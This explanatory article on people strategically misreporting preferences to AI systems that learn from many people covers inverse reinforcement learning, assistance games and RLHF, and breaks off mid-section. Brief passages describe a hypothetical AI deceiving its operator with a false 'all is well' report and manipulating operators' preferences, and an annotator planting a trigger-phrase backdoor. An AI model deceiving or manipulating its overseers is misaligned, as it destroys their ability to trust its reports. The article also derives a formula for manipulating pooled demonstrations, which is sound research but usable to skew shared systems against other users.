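# Strategic misreporting of preferences to AI systems that learn from many people

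## How an AI system learns preferences, and what it means to mislead it

Some AI systems learn their goals from evidence about what people want. They use this evidence to estimate people's preferences, then act on the estimate. The evidence can be a stated request, a choice between two alternatives, or the way a person performs a task. A system that serves several people has to balance their preferences, and a person who understands this may get a better result by misrepresenting their own. Economists have studied such strategic misreporting for decades, especially in voting. Detailed analyses of it in AI systems that learn preferences from behaviour date from 2020, and results on the training of language models followed.

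### Learning from one person

A household robot is learning the preferences of a woman named Ines, who makes coffee every morning. A reward function describes numerically how much she values each state or action. It might assign 5 to a morning with coffee, 2 to a morning with tea and 0 to a morning with neither, and subtract a little for every minute of waiting. Only the proportions between these numbers matter. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) notes that rescaling a reward function leaves the best course of action unchanged, so multiplying every number by ten would describe the same preferences.

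In value learning, a machine infers people's preferences from evidence, instead of being given a list of them, and then acts on what it has inferred. An early statement of the idea appears in *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a technical report by Nate Soares. Soares discusses how to build a system that learns what to value, because a formal specification may fit human intentions poorly.

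The main method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which searches for the reward function that best explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. When Ines passes over the tea and waits four minutes for the coffee machine, the robot infers that having coffee instead of tea is worth at least a four-minute wait to her. This inference depends on an assumption about how behaviour relates to reward, and the classic one is that people act optimally. Many later methods assume only that people choose better options more often than worse ones, a model described in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

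Even with the premise in place, many reward functions fit the evidence. Ines may like coffee, or she may like standing in a warm kitchen. A reward function that gives zero to everything also fits, because under it nothing she does could be a mistake. The robot has to use prior knowledge to choose among the candidates.

A robot that inferred Ines's reward function and adopted it as its own would not help her. It would wash its own face and try to drink the coffee, as the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell put it in a podcast interview with Filan (2021). The assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this problem. It has two players, a human and a robot. Chance sets the initial state of the world and the human's reward function. Only the human sees the reward function, but the robot knows which ones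 are possible and how likely each is. In every round both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same payoff, which is the human's reward. Because the robot shares Ines's payoff, playing well means having her coffee ready while she is still washing her face.

Because Ines and the robot have identical payoffs, neither can gain by making the other worse off. Ines wants the robot to know that she likes coffee, because it will use the knowledge for her benefit and a false signal would only leave her without coffee. She may even go out of her way to teach the robot what she likes.

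For years researchers solved only small versions of such games, with around ten possible reward functions or fewer. Then Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. When a player traces the outline of a house, the assistant digs out the foundation. If it has built the walls too high and the player knocks out one block, it removes the other excess blocks. Human players needed significantly fewer actions with its help, but each game still had only one human player.

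Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the more familiar route. Laidlaw and colleagues describe training that ends in RLHF or one of its variants as the dominant pipeline for general AI assistants. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks RLHF into three steps. First, people, here called labelers, evaluate a model's outputs, typically by marking which of two they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those evaluations. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. Like IRL, RLHF assumes that people's choices reflect a reward function. But labelers judge outputs instead of giving demonstrations as Ines did, and the judgments of many labelers are usually pooled.

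### Serving several people

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), a workshop paper from July 2020, extended the assistance game to one robot that acts for many people, its principals. A second paper with nearly the same title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) developed the analysis that December. A robot with many principals needs a way to combine their reward functions into one objective. The usual way is to add up everyone's rewards, which is one measure of social welfare, and pick the action with the highest total. An egalitarian would instead maximise the reward of the worst-off person. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the average reward, which ranks the options in the same order as the sum.

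Adding up different people's rewards requires a common scale, which their behaviour does not provide. Multiplying all of Ines's rewards by ten changes nothing while she lives alone, but it gives her ten times the weight when her rewards are added to a neighbour's. One model in the July paper handles this by assuming that each person's rewards add up to the same total.

Disagreement changes the game in a more basic way, because the robot maximises the total while each person wants their own part of it to be large. Payoffs are no longer identical, so the reason Ines had for being truthful no longer applies.

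People can mislead even a system as simple as a thermostat. In *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) imagine a building where the heating follows the mean of the temperatures that occupants request in a survey. Suppose Ines and Karl share an office there. He wants 18 degrees and she wants 22. If both answer truthfully, they get 20. If Ines asks for 26 instead, the mean rises to 22, the temperature she wanted.

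Averaging is a reasonable rule. Suppose each person's discomfort is the square of the distance between the room temperature and their ideal, and their reward is the negative of their discomfort. The average of the true ideals is then the temperature with the highest social welfare. Averaging people's requests misses this temperature only when some of them misreport their ideals.

| Rule and requests | Room | Karl's discomfort | Ines's discomfort | Total |
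|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average; Karl 18, Ines 22 (both honest) | 20 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Average; Karl 18, Ines 26 | 22 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Average; Karl 14, Ines 26 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Lower request; Karl 18, Ines 22 (both honest) | 18 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Ines's false request removes her own discomfort, quadruples Karl's and doubles the total. If the dial runs from 14 to 26, Karl can respond by asking for 14, which brings the room back to 20. Neither of them can then do better by changing their request. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, prove more generally that when requests are averaged, everyone in equilibrium, with at most one exception, asks for an extreme. They quote Francis Galton's 1907 complaint that averaging gives power "to cranks in proportion to their crankiness".

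The room ends up at the temperature that honest requests would have produced, but this is partly luck, because Karl's and Ines's ideals lie at equal distances from the middle of the dial. The requests also no longer indicate what either of them likes, which matters a good deal for a system that reuses what it has learned. If Karl later gets his own office, a system that treats his request as his true preference will set it to 14.

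### Misreports and strategyproof rules

Ines's request for 26 degrees is a misreport, which is a statement, comparison label or demonstration that a person chooses, for their own benefit, to make the system infer something other than their true preferences. With a more elaborate thermostat, she could misreport without stating a number. She could give a false demonstration by sitting in a coat in view of its camera. Or, if the system asked her to compare 21 degrees with 25, she could pick 25 although 21 is closer to her ideal.

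A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Averaging fails this test even though Ines would have no reason to lie if Karl also wanted 22, because a single case in which lying helps is enough to disqualify a rule. Setting the heating to the lower of the two requests is strategyproof. If Karl asks for 18, Ines cannot raise the temperature above 18, and Karl already has what he wants. This rule is closely related to the median, which Caragiannis and colleagues show to be immune to manipulation as long as each person likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal.

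The last row of the table shows the drawback of the lower-request rule. Even when both people are honest, total discomfort is 16, the same as under averaging when Ines lied. Temperature is also an easy case, because the options lie on a line. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory shows that there are almost no acceptable strategyproof rules when preferences can take any shape.

The definition carries over to RLHF with small changes. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method strategyproof if no labeler can expect a final model that is better for them by labeling according to a reward function other than their true one, whatever the other labelers' data. A weaker version allows a labeler to gain by misreporting, but never more than a stated amount. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method for learning from groups with different preferences, shows only that it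 meets the weaker version, and notes that conventional preference-learning algorithms do not meet the strict standard either.

### What does not count as a misreport

People often send learning systems wrong signals without any strategic intent. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf thinking it contains tuna. A system that infers that Ben likes anchovies is wrong, but Ben was not trying to mislead it. Casper and colleagues list more mundane causes of error among labelers, such as limited time and waning attention, and point out that pay per example rewards careless work. A labeler who clicks carelessly to finish early benefits from the bad labels, but not through their effect on what the model learns, so this too falls outside the definition.

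Deliberate misreporting and honest error are hard to tell apart in data. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that even truthful labelers choose with some randomness and so sometimes mark the worse output as better. In their model, a strategic labeler can label according to a false reward function but cannot flip individual labels afterward. They argue that allowing flips would blur the line between manipulating labels and correcting noise.

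Preferences can also change. Ines may ask for 22 in January and 19 in July and mean it both times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences shift with time and context, and that people construct them from reasons and values rather than consulting a fixed internal list. Besides making old data unreliable, this raises a problem for formal work on misreporting, which assumes that there is a true preference for a misreport to depart from. If someone has not made up their mind, it is unclear what an honest report would be.

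Sabotage is another separate problem. Casper and colleagues describe how a malicious annotator could plant a hidden behaviour in a model by favouring harmful outputs whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. Researchers who work on this threat typically assume that an adversary has corrupted some fraction of the data, and look for training methods that survive it. Researchers who work on misreporting study what would give people a reason to be truthful. That approach makes sense for Karl and Ines, whose comfort the thermostat is meant to serve, but little sense for an outsider who wants the system to fail, because no fairer way of adding up preferences would change that person's goal.

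The line between misreporting preferences and vandalism is not always clear. In 2016, Twitter users took less than a day to get Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to include racist remarks in its posts. Fickinger and colleagues, in a December 2020 paper, treat these users as people who liked offensive entertainment and exaggerated that preference to get more of it. Microsoft could just as reasonably have called them vandals. Which description fits depends on whose preferences the system was supposed to count, which a learning algorithm cannot determine.

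Both 2020 papers state that existing value-learning methods take people's demonstrations to be truly representative of their preferences. In 2025, Kleine Buening and colleagues said much the same about RLHF research on people with conflicting preferences. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that IRL assumes the person does not know the robot is watching. This raises the historical question of whether early work on value learning and assistance games assumed that people are honest, or only that they have nothing to gain by lying. It also raises the practical question of what such a system learns once people know it is learning from them and want different things from it.

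## What early value-learning work assumed about honesty

Early value-learning researchers seldom discussed lying. Work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumed that people behave sincerely. The assistance game did not need this assumption, because a person who shares a payoff with the robot has nothing to gain by deceiving it. One proposal from 2004 did not use people's reports directly. The criticism in the two 2020 papers, that existing methods take demonstrations to be truly representative of people's preferences, is therefore correct for IRL but only partly correct for the other work.

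### Watching an expert

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Optimal behaviour earns a person as much reward as possible on the task at hand. This definition excludes people who do the task badly and people who change their behaviour for the observer, since doing so generally reduces their reward on the task. The assumption of optimal behaviour therefore already includes honesty, which doesn't have to be assumed separately.

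This was a fair starting point for the uses that Ng and Russell had in mind. One was to find out which reward function a natural system is optimising. A foraging animal, for example, does not care what a biologist concludes about its preferences. The other was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine acquires a skill from someone who already has it. That person may well know that the machine is observing them, but they usually want it to learn.

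Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the premise by assuming only that the expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward function. Their main example is highway driving, which they say they can do competently without being able to write down a reward function for it. They suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. Their algorithm adds up each feature over the expert's driving, then searches for a way of driving with nearly the same totals. Ways of driving with nearly the same totals earn nearly the same reward whatever the weights are, so the algorithm can succeed without finding the expert's true weights.

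This guarantee also holds when the demonstrator is insincere. Suppose a driver who likes to go at 110 km/h drives at 80 while the machine is recording. The machine learns to drive at 80, and judged by the driver's real preferences, the result is about as good as the demonstration. A lone demonstrator gets roughly what they demonstrate, so they may as well demonstrate what they want. The protection would disappear if the algorithm averaged the tallies of several drivers, because each could then exaggerate to pull the average toward what they want, as Ines did with the thermostat.

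### Teaching a robot that shares your payoff

In their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the premise of IRL the demonstration-by-expert assumption. Under it, a person maximises their immediate reward as if no robot existed. They proved that a person in an assistance game may do better by violating this assumption and giving up a little reward now to teach the robot something useful.

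To use the paper's example, suppose Ines wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely. Ines first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends.

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. She makes one of each only at 0.5, where she is indifferent. A robot that expects an expert and sees two staples therefore concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It does best to act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

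Now let θ be 0.49, so that Ines likes staples very slightly more.

| Ines makes | Robot then makes | Reward from her items | Reward from the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples (expert behaviour) | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 0.98 | 44.10 | 45.08 |

Ines gives up 0.02 immediately by making one of each, but gains 4.10 later. One of each brings her a total of 51 whatever θ is, while two staples followed by 90 more bring 92(1 − θ). These totals are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, two paperclips become the better choice when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between these two values, whereas an expert would do so only at 0.5.

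Is Ines being honest? A robot that expects an expert will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, which is false but much closer to the true value of 0.49 than the 0.25 it would otherwise have inferred. A robot that understands her strategy will conclude only that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, which is true. In both cases she chose her action for its effect on the robot's beliefs, and that effect serves the robot's objective as well as hers.

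The paper also tests teaching in simulation. For the first half of each game, a program playing the human steers a robot around a grid. The robot then starts from a random position and acts on what it has learned. In one illustrated case, the expert demonstration goes to the spot with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstration visits both areas of high reward. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot learned significantly more from teaching than from expert behaviour on every measure. It learned best when it modelled the human as good but imperfect at the task. If it models the human as perfect, many reward functions predict the same path, so the human cannot signal which one is theirs. These tests are evidence that teaching helps the robot learn, but because a program played the human, they don't show whether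 people would teach this way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected people to depart from the behavior a robot assumes, warning designers that "the demonstrator is incentivized to deviate from R's assumptions", where R is the robot. They had helpful deviations in mind, but a person whose interests differ from the robot's can also choose actions to influence its beliefs. The multi-principal papers addressed this possibility in 2020.

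In its review of related work, the 2016 paper mentions earlier attempts to infer players' payoffs from games in which their interests conflict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be interesting to extend their own model in a similar way, "akin to mechanism design", to a robot that serves a group of humans with possibly competing objectives. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people with private information produce a good collective outcome. Its practitioners try to make truthfulness worthwhile rather than assume it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues evidently saw that their argument from shared payoffs covered only one person, but they did not pursue this further.

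Another passage shows how much the argument depends on there being one person. In the principal–agent problems that economists study between employers and employees, trouble arises because the employee has their own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot has none, so any misalignment comes entirely from its not knowing the correct reward function. With several principals, trouble can also arise because the people the robot serves want different things from it.

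### Extrapolating wishes instead of collecting them

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) instead proposed that a superintelligent AI should carry out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that people's wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would not help him.

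The AI would work out what Fred wants from a detailed model of his mind, possibly from a full readout of his brain state. It would treat his request as just one more fact about him. If he lied, a good enough model would include the lie and his reason for telling it, so he would gain nothing. The essay describes a goal but no method for reaching it, so this immunity to lying is hypothetical.

Yudkowsky mentions strategic behaviour once, when answering a question about how detailed the extrapolation must be, and does not develop the point. He would enjoy knowing that his personal choices counted, but would not want to understand their effect so well that he was tempted to "manipulate my extrapolated vote" for childish purposes. On this view, obscurity protects the system because nobody can exploit an influence they do not understand.

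Yudkowsky gives much more space to a conflict that would come earlier. People who cannot change the result by lying about their wishes might still fight over the procedure that extrapolates those wishes, and he wants to avoid giving them a motive. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world. Yudkowsky replies that he will delete the adviser's name from any advice about whom the AI should serve, then ask what general policy the adviser would want. This addresses self-interest, but only at the stage of choosing a rule.

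Whether lying is useless depends on how well the AI can read minds. Yudkowsky speculates that very rough models of people, built from little information, might be enough to predict some of what they would want. An AI with such models would have to rely more on what people say and do, which they control. The essay also suggests that a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, though he later makes this rule an optional extra. Exaggeration achieves nothing if the AI measures strength directly in people's minds, but if it estimates strength from their statements, people have the same reason to exaggerate as Ines had when she asked for 26 degrees. He also expects direct voting to take over once people are wise enough for it. Reports would matter a great deal then, but he does not discuss strategic voting.

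### Deception in the other direction

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers two ways for a system to learn what its operators value. The operators could label examples of good and bad outcomes, or the system could build a model of them and extract their preferences from it. He says nothing about operators or anyone else misreporting what they want.

When Soares writes about deception, it is the machine that deceives. In one example, an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend, report that all is well and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second course. Soares also worries that a system might manipulate its operators into preferences that are easier to satisfy. The human failings in his paper are innocent. Operators may know their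 own goals poorly or forget to tell the system that dolls imitating happy people have no value.

Near the end, Soares warns that a superintelligent system in the hands of a small group would create a moral hazard, and that it ought to serve all of humanity. He treats the question of how to resolve conflicting preferences as an open philosophical problem. A member of that small group who labelled outcomes in their own favour would be misreporting in the sense that later researchers study, but Soares does not make the connection.

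### Several principals before 2020

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) were already asking how a robot should serve principals who differ in their beliefs as well as their desires. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the cake's color.

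Critch and Russell develop a general theorem from this. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. To follow such a policy, the robot must shift priority over time towards the principal whose beliefs better predict what the robot observes.

The theorem takes the principals' desires as given and assumes that the principals know one another's beliefs. Critch and Russell call the second assumption critical and hope later researchers can remove it. They do not discuss lying, but a small change to their example shows the kind of lie this assumption rules out. Suppose the robot must ask Alice and Bob what they believe, and then maximises the sum of their expected values. Bob answers truthfully, but Alice says she is only 50% sure of red.

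| Cake | All to Alice | Split | All to Bob | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 12 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | All to Alice |
| Green | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | Split |

Alice still gets the whole cake if it is red, and she now gets half if it is green. By her real beliefs she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27. Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18. Alice is lying about her beliefs rather than her preferences, but both kinds of lie work because the robot relies on a number that she controls. Critch and Russell come closest to the issue when they suggest that future models of bargaining should allow for people's partial ability to detect one another's intentions.

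Other proposals drew on voting. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues asked how to give AI systems moral judgment without writing many ad hoc rules. In lecture slides, Conitzer (2023) lists disagreement among people as a concern about learning morality from them, and says the 2017 paper raised new questions in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions.

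Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a working system from the answers of 1.3 million people to the Moral Machine, a website that presents dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to endanger. The system learns a model of people's preferences in advance and combines those preferences when a new dilemma arises. Visitors to the website had little reason to answer strategically, since no car was going to act on their answers. That would change if carmakers adopted the method. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) later examined strategic effects in a version that infers a list of weights for each participant and averages the lists. A car would score its options with the averaged weights and take the highest-scoring one. As with the office thermostat, a participant who expects others to disagree has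 a reason to overstate, though here the system averages several numbers per person instead of one.

### Was it reasonable to start with one person?

Critch and Russell describe the task of aligning a machine with one person, or with a team in close agreement, as "already a very difficult one", which IRL and the assistance game had only begun to address. It made sense to study that case first, because a robot that cannot work out what one person wants cannot balance that person's wishes against someone else's.

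There was also a mathematical reason to assume shared payoffs. Finding the best joint strategy for cooperating players who hold private information is extremely hard in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, which is exponentially easier. The reduction relies on shared payoffs because one planner can choose strategies for both players only if they want the same thing. Even with this simplification, it took until 2025 for Laidlaw and colleagues to train an assistant that could handle a very large number of possible goals.

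But researchers could have studied incentives alongside inference, without waiting for progress on the one-person case. In the thermostat example, each person's preference is a single number, so the system has almost nothing to learn, yet Ines still gains by lying. Economists had also been working on the incentive problem for decades. Critch and Russell cite a 1979 paper by the economist Roger Myerson with "incentive compatibility" in its title. In 2019, researchers working on non-cooperative IRL did begin to consider a person whose interests conflict with the learner's.

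The defence works best for the 2016 paper, which states that its human and robot share a payoff and names the field to consult when there is more than one human. It does not cover systems that already combined many people's preferences. Critch and Russell can reply that they wanted to isolate the effect of differing beliefs, which is a legitimate reason to hold honesty fixed. RLHF developers have less excuse when they train a single reward model on the pooled judgments of labelers who want different things, because the assumption of sincerity comes from a setting in which no one had to compete with other people's preferences.

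## How exaggeration shifts what the system learns

Suppose Ines now has to share the paperclip-and-staple robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with Karl. The robot can still make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Karl and the numbers below are for illustration. Ines's θ, the value she places on a paperclip, is 0.6, and Karl's is 0.4. To keep things simple, the robot asks both of them for their θ instead of watching them work, then makes whatever has the highest total value according to their answers.

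Everyone values a paperclip and a staple together at 1, so 50 of each are worth 50 per person whatever people claim. The robot values 90 paperclips, per person, at 90 times the average claimed value of one paperclip. It therefore makes only paperclips when that average is above 5/9 (about 0.56), only staples when it is below 4/9 (about 0.44), and 50 of each in between.

| True θ (Ines, Karl) | Claimed θ | Robot makes | Worth to Ines | Worth to Karl | Total |
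|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 (both honest) | 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.4 | 90 paperclips | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0 | 90 staples | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.4 (both honest) | 90 paperclips | 81 | 36 | 117 |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 1, 0 | 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If Ines claims 0.8 instead of 0.6, the average claim rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the robot makes 90 paperclips instead of 50 of each item. She gains 4 and Karl loses 14. The robot calculates a total value of 108 from the claims, but the true total falls from 100 to 90. Ines would not benefit from this exaggeration if her θ were 0.55, because she would value 90 paperclips at 49.5 and 50 of each item at 50.

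Karl can respond by claiming 0, which gets him 90 staples, and Ines can then respond by claiming 1. Neither can then gain by changing their claim. The two exaggerations cancel out, as with the thermostat, and the robot goes back to making 50 of each.

The exaggerations cancel out only because Ines and Karl are evenly matched. Suppose Ines's θ is 0.9 instead. Honest answers now produce 90 paperclips and a total of 117. Karl prefers 50 of each and can get them by claiming 0. People with strong preferences have the least room to exaggerate, so Ines can only raise her claim from 0.9 to 1. That isn't enough to prevent the 50-50 split, and the total falls to 100. Claims of 1 and 0 show which item each person prefers but not how strongly, and the strength of Ines's preference was the reason for making 90 paperclips.

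### The model of 2020

A robot that learns from demonstrations infers preferences from behaviour instead of asking for a number, so a person who wants to exaggerate has to find behaviour that leads it to the wrong conclusion. Fickinger and colleagues showed how to do this in July 2020, at a workshop on incentives in machine learning, and developed the analysis for a workshop on cooperative AI that December. They all worked at Berkeley, and several had helped to create the one-person theory. Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers, and Andrew Critch, who had written with Russell about robots with several principals, joined them for the second.

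Several researchers were interested in the subject in 2020. In *2020 Progress Report*, an account of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI dated September, Russell (2020) mentions unpublished work on giving people an incentive to reveal their preferences honestly. That spring he had also taught a graduate course on making decisions for many people, together with professors of economics and philosophy. In *Cooperative AI*, their call for papers for the December workshop, Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020) ask how machines can adequately learn human preferences and suggest mechanism design as one way to foster cooperation.

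The December model is set in a world with a finite number of states and actions, known rules for moving between states, and a fixed number of time steps. Each of N people has a private reward function and gives the robot one demonstration, which is a sequence of states and actions. The robot sees all N demonstrations, then decides how to act in the same world. It aims to maximise the sum of everyone's true rewards, but each person chooses a demonstration to maximise their own reward from the robot's behaviour.

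Because everyone gives exactly one demonstration, nobody can gain influence by demonstrating more often. Real systems may lack this protection. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay sent it a very large number of extreme messages.

The July version lets each person give several demonstrations and counts the reward they earn while giving them, so lying can lose them reward. Both papers use theorems from voting theory to show that nearly every reasonable way of combining the demonstrations leaves someone with a reason to misreport. The theorems prove that a profitable misreport exists but don't show what it looks like. Fickinger and colleagues also show how to find one for one widely used learning method.

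### Pooling demonstrations

The method is maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model how drivers choose routes. They collected over 100,000 miles of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and fitted a single reward function to trips from the whole group. Route features included the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind.

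Pooling the drivers' data made sense because the purpose was to predict and recommend routes, so a driver had little to gain by taking a detour to mislead the model. Drivers might have more to gain if the city used the fitted preferences to decide which roads to widen. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe a close relative of the method as the most popular form of IRL at the time. They also mention that carmakers can learn from their customers' driving. Those customers have a stake in how their next car behaves.

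Let f be the feature counts of a demonstration, which are the totals of each feature over all its steps. Let w be a list of weights, one per feature, so that the demonstration's reward is w·f. The robot models people as good but imperfect at earning reward. It treats the probability of a demonstration as proportional to exp(w·f), so equally rewarding routes are equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

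The robot looks for the weights that make the N demonstrations it has seen most probable. The logarithm of their joint probability is

w·(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) − N log Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over every possible demonstration. At the best weights, the slope of this expression is zero. The slope is

(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) − N F(w),

where F(w) stands for the average feature counts that the robot expects from someone with weights w. Setting the slope to zero gives

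F(w) = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N.

The robot learns the weights under which an imperfect person's demonstrations would, on average, match the average of those it has seen. Each demonstration affects the result only through that average, so one that shifts the average also changes what the robot learns.

### Cancelling out everyone else

Ines wants the robot to act on her weights alone. It will do so if the average of all the demonstrations equals the counts that it expects from someone like her. Call these her ideal counts. The other people's demonstrations are outside her control, so she has to choose her own to make the average come out right:

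her demonstration = N × her ideal counts − the sum of everyone else's counts.

Suppose Ines and Karl each make ten items while the robot watches. The robot expects someone with Ines's preferences to make six paperclips and four staples on average, and someone with Karl's to make four and six. If both do this, the average is five of each, and the robot concludes that paperclips and staples are equally valuable. To move the average to (6, 4) while Karl still makes (4, 6), Ines must make twice (6, 4) minus (4, 6), which is eight paperclips and two staples. The robot then learns exactly what it would if it were serving two people with her preferences, so Karl's demonstration no longer has any effect on the result.

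The false claim of 0.8 in the opening example follows the same formula, since 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 is 0.8.

The target also equals Ines's ideal counts plus, for every other person, her ideal counts minus theirs. If the others want what she wants, these differences are zero and she has nothing to correct. The more they differ from her, and the more of them there are, the further she has to go in the opposite direction. Fickinger and colleagues write that a strategic person will act as if they like or dislike something more than they really do.

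One person's influence on the average shrinks as the group grows, so the target is often out of reach, but exaggerating can still decide a close case. Suppose the robot in the opening example serves Ines and nine colleagues, all of whom honestly claim 0.4. Her target is 10 × 0.6 − 9 × 0.4 = 2.4, but she cannot claim more than 1. Claiming 1 raises the average only from 0.42 to 0.46, but that takes it past 4/9, so the robot makes 50 of each instead of 90 staples. Ines gains 14, her colleagues lose 4 each, and the total falls from 522 to 500. If her colleagues had all claimed 0.3, no claim she could make would have changed what the robot made.

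The method for manipulating a robot that learns from several people grew out of a method for teaching a robot that learns from one. In the 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated human balance the reward from a demonstration against how closely the demonstration's feature counts matched those the robot would expect from the human's true weights. In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues kept this balance for two people but replaced the target counts with twice those counts minus the other person's, to cancel out the other person's influence. With only one person (N = 1), the manipulation target is the same as the teaching target.

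### Copying the average or acting on it

How much anyone can gain depends on what the robot does with the weights it has fitted. It could imitate the demonstrations, behaving so that its feature counts match their average. When rewards are linear in the features, matching the counts also matches the reward, as with Abbeel and Ng's driving algorithm. Ines's reward would then be the average of what her demonstration and Karl's are each worth to her. She can change only her own, so she should demonstrate whatever is worth most to her, which is ten paperclips, regardless of what Karl does. An expert who ignored the robot would do the same, so she doesn't need the formula in this case.

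This argument works only if rewards are linear in whatever the robot tracks. A driver who likes 110 km/h and dislikes both 80 and 140 does not have a reward that is linear in speed. If the robot tracks only average speed, that driver can gain by exaggerating even when the robot does nothing but imitate.

In both 2020 papers the robot plans the best course of action for the fitted weights rather than just imitating the demonstrations, so a small change in the average can change everything it does. Suppose the robot can also make pins, which Ines likes almost as much as paperclips and far more than staples. It will make only the item with the highest fitted weight. Two colleagues demonstrate only pins and two demonstrate only staples. If Ines demonstrates her favourite, paperclips, then pins and staples tie and the robot may make staples. If she demonstrates pins, it makes pins. Her best demonstration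 now depends on what her colleagues do, and it is not the one an expert would give.

The robot's final planning step therefore matters more than the derivation alone suggests. A designer who wants to limit manipulation could have the robot imitate a mixture of the demonstrations instead of committing to a single plan. But the robot would then lose the main benefit of learning a reward function, the ability to find a plan better for the group than anything an individual demonstrated.

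### Finding the best false demonstration

Under some voting rules, working out a profitable lie can be so hard that a would-be manipulator has little chance of finishing the calculation. Voting researchers have sometimes hoped that this difficulty would protect a system. Fickinger and colleagues argue that learning by feature matching has no such protection.

The problem looks hard at first because there are too many possible sequences of moves to check. A person who can move in four directions at each of 40 steps has 4^40 of them, or about 10^24.

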